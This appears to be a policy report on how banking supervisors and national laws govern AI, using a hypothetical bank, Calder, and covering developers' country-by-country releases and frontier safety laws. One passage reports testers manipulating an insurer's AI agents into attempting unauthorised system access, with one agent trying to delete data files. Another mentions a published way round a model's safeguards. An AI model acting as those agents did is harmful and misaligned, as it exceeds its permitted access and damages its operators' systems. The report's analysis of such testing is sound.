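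In New York, the US guidance covers the scoring model, which fits its definition, but not the agent, which may do more to determine the result. If the agent misreads a payslip and enters the wrong income, even a perfectly validated scoring model will produce the wrong score. Calder would be sensible to test the two together, but the guidance doesn't call for that.

In Frankfurt the agent will probably count as high-risk, because its recommendation assesses a person's creditworthiness. The Act makes an exception for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. Calder would therefore have a weak case for arguing that the agent merely prepares the loan officer's decision, since judging someone's finances from their personal data looks very much like profiling.

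Starting early could help Calder more, because the Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already in use when its duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. But developers update AI agents often, so Calder could not rely on this exemption for long. EU data protection law, which already applies, also limits decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement. The loan officer therefore needs enough time and information to disagree with the agent.

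Singapore's guidelines cover all AI, so no one has to decide whether the tool is a model, an agent or a credit-scoring system. Calder still has to judge how risky the tool is, and MAS can challenge that judgment.

| | New York | Frankfurt | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the agent covered? | No, but the scoring model it uses is | Very probably, as high-risk credit scoring | Yes |
| What must Calder document? | Nothing specific to the agent; the reasons for each refusal under lending law | Technical design, risks, logs, human oversight and effects on fundamental rights | Risks and controls through the agent's life; the draft also called for an AI inventory |
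| Who is accountable? | The bank and its management, under general banking and lending law | Calder as provider and deployer; its management body for cyber risk | The board and senior management, even for AI from a supplier |
| By when? | Model guidance since 17 April 2026; no date for agents | 31 October 2026 for the cyber plan; 2 December 2027 for the high-risk duties | 7 October 2027 for oversight and risk systems; 7 October 2028 for life-cycle controls |

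In this example, the Federal Reserve is the home supervisor and oversees the whole group, but it has the least specific expectations and no guidance on agents. If Calder designs and updates the agent in New York, MAS and the German authorities will ask the local offices for evidence that only the parent has. The parent therefore has a practical reason to produce that evidence, even if the Federal Reserve never asks for it.

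The differences also create some room for arbitrage. Temesvary found that US banks facing powerful host supervisors did more direct lending from home. Calder could try the same by lending to Singaporean customers from New York instead of through its Singapore branch, and expectations addressed to the branch might then not cover the agent. This would not work for an applicant in Munich, because the AI Act would still apply. Personal loans are also poorly suited to this approach, since a lender usually needs a local licence to offer them.

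### More, different or incompatible

Supervisors' expectations can differ because one asks for more than another. Singapore wants controls on AI agents, which the United States doesn't yet ask for. The EU wants an assessment of fundamental rights, which neither of the others requires in that form. Expectations also differ within the EU. CMS's *Hungarian National Bank issues guidelines for AI use in credit institutions* describes a recommendation that banks submit an AI strategy by 30 June 2026, with contents that go beyond the AI Act. A bank can deal with any of these differences by doing the extra work only where a supervisor wants it, or by doing it everywhere.

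Sometimes two supervisors want much the same thing in different forms. Both Singapore and the EU expect a bank to know which of its AI systems could do serious harm. The EU largely decides this by law, with a list of high-risk uses, while MAS leaves the bank to rate each use itself. Calder's agent would count as important under both methods, but Calder would need a legal analysis for one authority and a scored assessment for the other. The FSB observes that there is no standard way to divide an AI system's life into stages, so two documents about "life-cycle controls" may divide it differently. Managing these differences is a large part of the work of a bank's compliance staff, and it costs money without making anyone safer. International coordination could help most easily here.

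Supervisors' demands are hardest for a bank when it cannot meet them all at once, but such conflicts seem to be rare. The American, Singaporean and euro-area expectations for AI contain no clear example. Most are broad principles that a bank can satisfy in several ways, and the American guidance can hardly create a conflict because banks are free to ignore it. Many duties also concern local customers, so a bank can follow opposite rules in two countries without breaking either.

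Testing for discrimination is an example. For most loans other than mortgages, US rules generally bar a lender from asking about an applicant's race. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data and, under strict conditions, allows them to use sensitive personal data to do it. Calder could not run the same test everywhere, but it could comply with both laws, less conveniently, by testing the agent on German data in Germany and using other methods in New York.

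Real conflicts are more likely over information than over AI. Data protection law, like bank secrecy law, can keep information from a home supervisor. If the Federal Reserve wanted the agent's full logs for German applicants, sending the logs to New York might breach EU rules on transferring personal data. Calder could often resolve this conflict by removing the names or arranging for American examiners to read the logs in Frankfurt.

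Conflicts could become more common as supervisors replace principles with detailed instructions. The ECB wants banks to install security fixes faster, and supervisors of model risk want banks to test changes before relying on them. A bank with enough staff can normally do both. But if one authority required a fix within two days and another required a month of testing before any change, a bank that ran one agent for all three cities would have to break one rule or split the agent in two.

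## How do global banks run one AI programme under several supervisors?

Large international banks seem to run AI mainly from the centre. They keep one policy and one list of AI uses for the whole group, then add what each local supervisor asks for. Most of the public evidence comes from case studies based on what banks chose to share, and it covers how banks track AI more than who can stop it in each country.

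### From a global policy to a local approval

Before anyone builds Calder's AI agent for personal loans, the board in New York needs a policy on what the group will and won't use AI for. The FSB suggests that a board could, for example, prohibit fully automated decisions in critical areas of the business. The policy also divides up the work. Usually, the lending department assesses its own tool, the risk department monitors AI across the group, and internal auditors check independently.

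Calder then enters the agent in a group-wide inventory. According to the FSB's June consultation, some large international banks keep one inventory for the whole organisation in dedicated software, while some that use less AI keep theirs in spreadsheets. An entry can record what an AI system is for, how risky it is, which other systems it depends on, who is responsible for it and who approved it. Some banks also record which tools an agent can use. A few of the more advanced banks "certify" agents shared by several departments, approving them for use only within set limits.

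The bank rates each AI use in its inventory, and the rating determines the controls. The FSB distinguishes a use's importance to the bank from the harm it could do. An agent with a minor task may still be dangerous if it can reach sensitive data. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the FSB's final report, published on 15 October, in which a large life insurer tested its AI agents. The testers could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. Such a weakness is the same in every country, so it makes sense to include limits on every agent's access in the group's baseline controls, which apply whatever the local supervisor expects.

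The harder decision is which local demands to add to the baseline and which to meet only where they apply. Suppose each difference between the Frankfurt version and the others costs Calder $500,000 a year to maintain. Keeping Frankfurt's detailed logs in the other two cities would cost $200,000, so Calder adds them to the baseline. If Frankfurt's supervisor also wants a second loan officer to check every refusal, extending that check to 100,000 refusals elsewhere at $12 each would cost $1.2 million, so Calder would do it only in Frankfurt. Once Calder has a separate Frankfurt version, each further difference costs less to maintain, so the baseline may stop growing.

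Finally, each legal entity has to approve the agent. The Frankfurt subsidiary's own risk and legal staff check the local additions and can approve the agent, attach conditions or refuse it. In the Singapore branch, the local check depends more on how much authority Calder gives the managers there.

Updates make this last step difficult. If New York changes the agent every month and Frankfurt takes two months to approve a change, Frankfurt will always be running an old version. Calder therefore needs a rule for which changes are large enough to require new approval. If the rule is too lenient, the agent could change substantially after its first local approval without being reviewed locally again.

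### Singapore's handbooks and the banks that helped write them

The most detailed public guide to this kind of programme comes from Project MindForge, a group of 24 banks, insurers and other firms that MAS brought together. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions* (Yeo, 2026) reports that the group's toolkit has a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page one for practitioners, and 23 pages of case studies. The participants include Singaporean banks such as DBS and OCBC, and firms with large businesses elsewhere, such as Standard Chartered and BlackRock.

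The executive handbook makes 17 recommendations, which the law firm Linklaters summarises. They cover the board's responsibilities, policies, an inventory, reviews before and after launch, and a process for handling changes. Most would fit easily into a global policy.

The toolkit's case studies come from DBS, the Swiss bank Julius Baer, the insurer Prudential and an unnamed investment firm. Yeo reports that DBS tracks all its AI models in a central repository and assesses each use for legal, security and ethical problems. One example is CodeBuddy, a coding assistant that DBS built and introduced in phases, with people overseeing it. These are the bank's own descriptions, and a coding assistant is an easier case than a tool that refuses loans.

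AI suppliers also took part. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Project MindForge* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the project's technology and consulting partners. Including them made sense because they know how their products work. But the toolkit also covers how banks should manage the risks of buying AI from such companies, and the companies would rather not face heavy demands from their customers.

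### Central control can speed up AI as well as restrain it

The FSB describes centralised, decentralised and mixed ways of running AI without preferring any. Its longest example is an unnamed global systemically important bank, one whose failure could endanger the world's financial system. The bank started with research, moved to practical uses after about a year, and eventually gave AI tools to tens of thousands of employees. When it reached the limits of letting each business develop its own AI, it set up a central group that reports to the chief executive.

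That group chooses which uses to pursue first, coordinates their launch across the bank, and ensures that every business applies the same risk and security standards. The FSB calls it an "enterprise accelerator", which is slightly worrying because the group also oversees standards. Elsewhere in the same consultation, the FSB says that risk management, testing and audit should stay independent of the people who develop AI. The bank may meet this requirement, since it could have a separate risk department that checks the central group's work. But the case study appears under a heading about "industry leadership", and nobody outside the bank can check how often anyone turned a use down.

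Centralisation helps host supervisors because a group with one inventory can at least say which AI its local office uses. But centralisation also makes arbitrage easier to plan. If Calder's managers can see every approval in one system, they can work out which entity approves risky tools fastest and with the fewest conditions.

### What the industry asked for

ASIFMA, a trade association with about 150 members, wrote to MAS in January 2026 to defend the centralised approach. MAS had proposed that firms with substantial AI risk set up a dedicated committee to oversee it. ASIFMA replied that most firms already had suitable committees, and that global or regional ones should count. It also asked MAS to let the senior risk officer be based elsewhere in the region and to accept an inventory kept at global or regional level.

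ASIFMA and MAS may have been closer than this suggests. ASIFMA pointed out that MAS had itself envisaged firms relying on a parent's framework in its consultation paper, and ASIFMA accepted that a firm should show how it had adapted that framework to Singapore. It also suggested a longer or phased timetable instead of the single 12-month transition MAS had proposed. MAS's final guidelines set two deadlines, 12 and 24 months after publication, though other respondents may also have asked for this.

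ASIFMA also asked which AI counts as relevant to Singapore. It might be AI that supports clients whose business a firm books there, AI that staff in Singapore use, or AI inside a global platform that has little to do with Singapore. If only the location of staff counted, Calder could have New York employees run the lending agent for Singaporean customers and leave it out of the Singapore inventory. Counting every global platform would fill the inventory with software that matters little in Singapore.

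It also complained that MAS used "use case", "model" and "system" interchangeably. Suppose one language model powers Calder's lending agent, a tool that summarises meetings and a tool that drafts fraud reports, and all three run in all three cities. An inventory of models would have one entry, an inventory of uses three, and an inventory of uses by legal entity nine. Only the last would show a supervisor which office had adopted which tool.

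In July, GFMA told the FSB that global firms need AI frameworks they can apply consistently across companies and countries while still meeting local requirements. It reported that rules already differed within some regions, even in their basic definitions. One illustration, which GFMA's letter cites for another point, is the ECB's March 2026 recommendation that the EU exclude simple statistical methods such as logistic regression from the AI Act's high-risk category because people can readily understand how they work. Many banks use logistic regression for credit scores, so whether those scores count as high-risk AI can depend on who wrote the definition.

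These letters come from the firms that would have to pay for compliance. Those firms know the costs well, but neither letter gives a figure or identifies two supervisory demands that a bank could not meet together. The letters also aren't independent, since ASIFMA is GFMA's Asian member. A consistent global framework could be strict or lenient, but the associations mostly asked for leniency. GFMA wanted the FSB to present AI inventories as one option among several and not to imply that every use needs human oversight. It did ask for more in one area, the monitoring of agents after launch. According to DIGIT, the FSB's final report added material on agents, documentation, transparency and suppliers, but the practices remain voluntary.

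### Why a supervisor wants someone local

A host supervisor may accept a global committee but still want someone it can easily reach to be responsible for the AI. If the lending agent starts rejecting good applicants at 3 p.m. in Singapore, it is 2 or 3 a.m. in New York, and the people who built the agent are probably asleep. A bank can also repeat the mistake of BCCI's supervisors internally if the branch manager and the global committee each assume the other is dealing with the agent.

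Making a local officer responsible for an AI system is only useful if that officer can intervene in it. ASIFMA asked MAS to clarify when it expects a "kill switch" that turns an AI system off immediately, because some systems may not allow one. It suggested alternatives, such as switching off part of a system or sending its work to a fallback. Calder's Singapore office needs to be able to do at least one of these things without permission from New York. Otherwise, MAS could blame the named officer in Singapore for a failure that the officer had little power to stop.

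A local committee also can't make up for information that suppliers withhold. GFMA noted that most of the large language models banks use come from a few suppliers that don't give banks access to their training data or testing methods. The FSB adds that a supplier may change the underlying model without adequate notice. If the New York office doesn't know that the model has changed, the Singapore office can't know either. The remedy is a better contract with the supplier, which a large group is more likely to get than a branch. So there is a reasonable case for leaving supplier checks and technical testing to the group and giving the local office the power to refuse a tool, restrict it or switch it off.

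### When only the American banks had the model

In spring 2026, large US banks had early access to Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic that was unusually good at finding software flaws, but euro-area banks did not. This was awkward for banking groups with offices on both sides of the Atlantic, because a single AI programme is supposed to give every office the same tools and safeguards.

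If Calder had been one of the banks with access, its Frankfurt subsidiary might still have benefited. New York could have found the flaws in software that all three offices share and sent Frankfurt the fixes. To check programs that only Frankfurt used, Calder could have sent the code to New York, which would have required the subsidiary to share details of its weaknesses, or let Frankfurt staff use the model directly, if Anthropic's terms allowed it. There seems to be no public account of which of these any US group did.

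The difference matters to the ECB, which supervises both the large subsidiaries of American banks and their European competitors. In its July letter, the ECB asked all of them for plans to deal with AI-enabled attacks. Two equally careful banks in Frankfurt could have been in quite different positions if one had a parent with access to Mythos. GFMA, which represents banks on both continents, played down the gap that month. It argued that existing models were good enough for much of this work and that banks might fall behind if they waited for the most advanced models before building expertise. That is sensible advice for a bank without access, but it doesn't show that the gap was harmless.

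The episode is a weak test of arbitrage, because Anthropic decided who got access to Mythos and the banks didn't choose a country for its rules. A group that used Mythos only in New York may have lacked permission to use it elsewhere. The episode does show that the tools available to a group's offices can differ for reasons unrelated to supervision, and anyone looking for arbitrage in banks' AI has to allow for that. Access can also change faster than law, since a developer can admit new customers at any time.

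### Has any bank sent risky AI to a lax entity?

No public case seems to show a bank placing a risky AI use in a particular legal entity because the supervisor there was less strict. Such a case would most likely come to light through an enforcement action, a supervisor's review of several banks, or a survey, but none of these is well suited to finding it.

An enforcement action requires a breach, and many of the relevant expectations are non-binding or haven't taken effect yet. Regulatory arbitrage is also usually legal, so a bank that did it carefully would commit no breach.

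A supervisor that reviews several banks mostly sees the offices in its own country. MAS could learn that Calder's Singapore branch uses the lending agent without a second check on refusals, but it would have to ask the parent whether the Frankfurt office has one. Surveys tend to ask whether banks use AI and what for. The FSB concluded from surveys and conversations with the industry that adoption varies between firms, sectors and countries, but different rules are only one of many possible reasons. Case studies are even less likely to reveal arbitrage, because banks volunteer them.

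The lack of a case may also mean that little arbitrage is taking place. In personal lending, the EU AI Act and local licensing leave a bank little room for it. AI that assesses loans to companies would be easier to move to another jurisdiction, since the Act does not class it as high-risk and banks have in the past booked such loans where capital rules were looser. But a bank would gain much less from escaping an AI guideline than from holding less capital, so banks might do the same with AI, but this is far from certain.

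Better data could settle much of this. The banks with the most advanced inventories already record each tool's purpose, risk rating and approvals. The FSB's consultation suggests recording the regions a use affects, but its list omits the legal entity that runs it. If the legal entity were added, the following records would be the most useful.

| Record for each AI use in each legal entity | What it would help to show |
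|---|---|
| Dates of the first live test and the full launch | Whether risky uses start where supervision is lighter |
| Approvals, refusals and conditions, with dates | Whether a use that one entity refused went ahead in another |
| Controls in each version | Whether the bank dropped safeguards in some countries |
| Location of customers, developers and the person responsible | Whether ordinary business reasons explain the choice |
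| Incidents and complaints | Whether customers were worse off |

A researcher could then compare risky and harmless tools from the same banks before and after a rule takes effect. Suppose banks launch 40% of each kind outside the EU first before the EU's duties begin, and the share then rises to 60% for risky tools and 45% for harmless ones. The five-point rise for harmless tools probably reflects a general shift in business, so the new duties might explain the other 15 points of the 20-point rise for risky tools.

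Even this comparison could mislead, because the AI Act's exemption for systems already in use gives banks a reason to launch risky tools in the EU shortly before December 2027. Launches there would drop in the following months even if no bank had moved anything abroad. The researcher would need several years of data on either side of the deadline, and would have to check whether the tools launched elsewhere also had fewer safeguards.

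## Do AI developers sell the same product in every country?

The large AI developers sell much the same models almost everywhere, but Europeans have sometimes had to wait for them or go without a feature that Americans already had. Developers mostly blamed these delays and gaps on data protection or competition law, and rarely on the EU AI Act. A few safeguards that began in one country, mainly ones that cost the developer little, have reached users everywhere.

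### How often Europe waited

The only systematic count of delayed and withheld releases seems to be *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, with the US as the baseline. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

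The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each of the 68 cases in the two markets. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially its limits on training models with personal data. It delayed models that handle images, audio or live video more than text-only models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, but its duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period, and authorities could not enforce them until August 2026.

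The British figure differs from the EU's even though Britain kept broadly the same data protection law after it left the EU. According to GovAI, this is because EU authorities enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to clarify how it applies to language models. If that is right, developers were responding to supervisors as much as to the written rules.

Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies held back a public release from either market. Regulators had clarified some of the law by then, and the companies had built larger compliance departments.

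The count relies on companies' publicly stated reasons and excludes features built on top of models, such as Apple's. Broader estimates suggest more delay. Euronews (2025) put the usual European lag for major technology products at three to five months, though it didn't attribute every delay to regulation. ACT, an industry group, reports that six in ten small technology firms in the EU and UK face delayed access to frontier models. This figure is compatible with GovAI's 11%, since one late model can affect thousands of firms.

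### What the companies blamed

| Product | Wait in the EU | Rule blamed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Four weeks without service, 2023 | Data protection |
| Google's chatbot Bard | Two months after its wider launch, 2023 | Data protection |
| Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, web version | 71 days, 2024 | Unclear |
| Google's AI Overviews | Ten months, 2024–25 | Unclear |
| Meta's AI assistant | Nine months after Meta paused the launch, 2024–25 | Data protection |
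| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | Four weeks, 2024 | AI Act, according to press reports |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Five months, 2024–25 | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | Nearly twelve weeks, 2024–25 | No particular rule |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Still withheld in October 2026 | Digital Markets Act |

On 30 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data because it saw no legal basis for using personal data to train ChatGPT and no check on users' ages. OpenAI cut off its Italian users, then restored the service on 28 April with clearer privacy information, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and an age question for Italians. OpenAI could make all these changes on its website, without retraining the model. Google similarly postponed Bard that year after the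 Irish data protection authority said it had received too little information.

The Claude case suggests that a delay can affect the product built around a model without affecting all access to the model. Europeans waited 71 days to use Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, on Anthropic's website. But GovAI notes that European software developers could buy access to the model on the day it launched in the United States.

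The AI Act was a doubtful explanation for the late arrival of ChatGPT's voice mode in the EU. According to Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, press reports pointed to the Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions. That ban covers only workplaces and schools, and it did not apply until February 2025. OpenAI released the feature across the EU in October 2024, although the law had not changed. Its lawyers may have wanted a few weeks to check, in which case the Act would have caused the delay without prohibiting the feature. Fortune (2025) blamed Europe's "stringent legal landscape" for Sora's delay, which is too vague an explanation to test.

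Apple has made the most specific complaint, about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law that requires the largest technology platforms to open some of their functions to rivals. If Apple's assistant can read a user's messages and operate other apps, a competitor could ask for the same access. Apple said in 2024 that this would endanger users' privacy and security, and it kept Apple Intelligence off European iPhones until spring 2025. Meanwhile, Europeans could use it on Macs, which the DMA doesn't cover, if they set the language to American English. That difference supports Apple's claim that the DMA caused the delay, but not necessarily its claim that it had no safe way to comply.

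The dispute over Siri AI is harder to judge because Apple and the EU blame each other for the delayed European rollout (ABC News, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, 2026). *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that, according to Apple, EU regulators had rejected every proposal it made. Negotiations were still stuck in October, according to *Apple-KI* (2026) in the Austrian newspaper Heute. Users in China also had to wait (Chen, *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, 2026), so the EU was not the only market Apple treated separately.

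Bologa reports that many European policymakers suspect American companies of delaying launches to make a political point. A company that wants a law changed does have a reason to publicize the law's drawbacks. But it also loses sales by withholding a new product from a market as large as the EU, so a purely political delay would be expensive to keep up for long. Consumer groups tend to accept the delays. *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) presents the wait as a trade-off the EU is willing to make for privacy and safety.

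### Meta's licence for everyone but Europeans

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The background was a dispute over data protection. A month earlier, at the request of Ireland's data protection authority, Meta had paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

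Meta's Llama models are *open-weight*, which means that anyone who accepts the licence can download a model and run it on their own computers. Blocking a website would not have been enough to keep Europeans out, so Meta wrote the exclusion into the use policy for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024. The policy denies the licence for the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. European developers could still use the text-only models. Meta repeated the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025, and it covered every model in that generation because all of them handle images.

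The policy makes an exception for the end users of products built on the models. Calder's New York parent could therefore have built a tool on Llama 3.2's image models and offered it to customers in Munich, while its Frankfurt subsidiary could not have got a licence to build the same tool. Splitting the market this way did little to keep the models' output away from Europeans, whom EU law is meant to protect, and mainly burdened European developers.

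### Grok and the pictures of real people

Sexualised images of real people are a hard case for selling different versions of an AI product in different countries, because the person pictured may live in a country with strict rules while the person who requests the image lives in one with lax rules. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs on request to make people appear undressed. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 of the resulting images showed children.

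X began by limiting image editing to paying subscribers. This closed only one route, since free users could still edit images on the desktop site or by holding a finger on a picture in the app, as TechSpot explained. On 14 January 2026 X announced two further restrictions, which DW quotes:

- The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users, wherever they were.
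- Users could no longer generate new images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Britain was one of them.

Under its announcement, X applied one restriction worldwide and the other country by country. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* gives the same interpretation, though some news reports described both restrictions as local.

X didn't explain why it treated the two differently. The most likely reason is that altering strangers' photographs had caused most of the outrage, and in many countries at once. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok and that California, Britain and the EU were investigating. With so many authorities objecting to the same function, X would have had few markets left in which to keep it.

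The restrictions were also incomplete. The morning after the announcement, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images through a button on X and on Grok's separate website and app. A free account in California could also still generate images of people in bikinis, though this may not have been a failure, because X had promised to block such images only where they were illegal. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that in June journalists at Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly. SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

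The EU then banned selling, supplying or using AI systems to make sexually explicit or intimate images of real people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026), providers of image tools must also build in safeguards against these uses, so the ban covers general chatbots as well as dedicated "nudification" apps. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

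According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), the ban concerns intimate body parts and sexually explicit acts. It seems not to cover a picture of someone in a bikini, so X's January rules went further in that respect. The European Commission is still taking comments on draft guidelines about the ban's limits.

On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU, according to research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the sites together had over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU. The only site that appeared to have gone was governed by Estonian law. One site on one day is weak evidence, but an operator within easy reach of an EU authority would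 plausibly be the first to leave. An anonymous operator abroad can ignore a large fine if it doesn't expect anyone to collect it. A week before the ban took effect, Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it.

The Commission has also turned to companies it can reach more easily. On the ban's first day, it used the Digital Services Act (DSA), an older law on large online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep the apps out of their app stores, search results and social networks, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission was already investigating X over Grok under the same law and had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child abuse images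 a "low risk item". She doubts that a new ban will help much if the Commission doesn't enforce the duties X already had.

### Safeguards that reached everyone

On 25 April 2023, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of its training data. OpenAI presented this as a general improvement and didn't credit the Italian authority. Business customers were also worried about confidential information, so OpenAI might have added the setting without the Italian order, but the timing suggests that the order at least sped up its release.

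Unlike OpenAI, Meta did not extend its opt-out to Americans. It gave Europeans a form for objecting before it began training on public posts in Europe in 2025. Both companies could easily tell which users were in Europe. They may have chosen differently because OpenAI was selling subscriptions to people who wanted the setting, while Meta would have lost training data without gaining revenue.

Watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify a picture as AI-made, have spread furthest. Google has added them to images since 2023, and OpenAI began attaching information about an image's origin in early 2024. Both companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop such methods, and both introduced them worldwide before EU law required it. The EU's duty to label AI-made content has covered systems already on the market only since 2 December 2026, so it had at most a remote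 influence on these decisions. Varying a mark by country also makes less sense than varying a chatbot's notice, because the marked file can travel to any country.

AI developers have added protections for children more because of lawsuits than because of product rules. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after a Californian couple sued it over their son's suicide. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November, after American families sued it. Neither company limited the change to the United States. A company that has admitted a danger in one country would find it hard to explain why it left children elsewhere exposed. OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour in January 2026, but delayed the system for some weeks in the EU, a stricter market, to deal with "regional requirements".

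The clearest case of one country's rule applying everywhere came from the United States. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals, including those living in the country, from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after someone published a way round Fable's safeguards. A developer can guess a user's country from an internet connection, but not their nationality. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* explains that this made selective blocking impractical, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It restored global access to Fable at the end of the month, when the government relaxed the controls, according to Fortune (2026). Bradford's non-divisibility is usually a matter of cost, but here Anthropic had no workable way to separate the users.

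GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access to new models than European regulation. Access is limited both by the June order and by developers, who have released several models only to selected organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos in the spring. Whether a European bank can get the newest model may therefore depend more on the US government and American developers than on the bank's own regulators.

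### How the 2022 forecast has fared

Siegmann and Anderljung's forecasts about high-risk products remain untested, but their predictions about competition and platform law look good so far. They thought that most of the DMA and DSA would have little effect on products outside Europe, but that the two laws might change how large companies deploy AI inside Europe more than the AI Act would. Apple's behaviour fits both predictions. If Apple opened its assistant to rivals everywhere, it would lose an advantage in markets where no law requires it to do so, so it has good reason to confine the DMA's effects to the EU.

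Meta's decisions fit less well with their forecast that rules on training data could spread. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from European developers instead of training a separate version for Europe or changing the models for everyone. Because it gave its open-weight models away, withholding them lost it little revenue. Companies that charge for their models had more to lose, which may be part of the reason Meta held back a larger share of its releases than any other company GovAI studied.

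Siegmann and Anderljung also expected the EU's bans to have little effect abroad. X's second restriction is consistent with that expectation because it applied only where the images were illegal, although it came months before the EU's ban. X applied its first restriction worldwide, but it was under pressure from several governments and the public, so that restriction is weak evidence of a Brussels effect.

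The rules that developers followed even where they didn't have to were mostly easy to meet, such as those met by a privacy setting or a hidden watermark. Developers complied only where required with rules that would give rivals access, limit training data or remove a popular function. Similarly, the websites that Yu and colleagues studied extended banners more widely than cuts in tracking.

Developers probably sell different versions in different countries less often than the public record suggests. Newspapers report it when Apple withholds a feature from 27 countries, so researchers can count such cases. But if a developer changes a model to satisfy one authority and ships the result to everyone, users see no difference between countries, and the company may never mention the reason. Nobody seems to have counted those cases, and outsiders could hardly do so without the developers' records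 of why they made each change.

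## Do frontier developers follow the strictest safety rule worldwide?

The largest AI developers seem to put each new model through one safety process, wherever they sell it. This resembles following the strictest rule worldwide, but developers had such processes before any law required them, and lawmakers built on those processes. The laws differ more in what developers must report, and to whom, than in the safety processes they require. Developers have little reason to give every authority as much information as the most demanding one asks for.

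### Three sets of rules for the same models

In the EU, the AI Act imposes duties on every provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. It presumes such risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to writing a safety framework, assessing each model's risks before release, and sending a full account to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act for these models. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the 2022 forecast of the Brussels effect, was one of the chapter's vice-chairs.

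California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the amendments replaced a test based on computing costs with a revenue threshold of $500 million, the same as California's. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the final version closely follows SB 53 but differs in a few important ways.

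| | EU code, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Providers of models with systemic risk, if they sign | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million a year | The same two tiers |
| What the developer publishes | Summaries of its framework and model reports, only where necessary to assess or reduce a risk | Its framework, and a report with each new model | Its framework and other risk documents |
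| What the authority gets in confidence | The full framework and model reports | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Internal deployment | The framework covers models the developer is building or using | The framework covers it, and the state gets a summary every three months or on another agreed schedule | The state gets summaries |
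| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California requires the most public disclosure, while the EU code requires more disclosure to the regulator. Under California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a large developer can redact trade secrets and security details from its framework, but it must describe what it removed and why. Under the EU code, a signatory must send the AI Office an unredacted report on a model, unless a national security law requires redactions, normally by the day the model goes on sale. The report must also outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, which a company would probably not want its rivals to read.

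A developer that wanted to follow the strictest rule on every point would therefore have to combine rules from different jurisdictions into a standard that no legislature has passed. It would publish what California requires, give regulators the confidential information that the EU code requires, and usually report incidents within New York's deadline.

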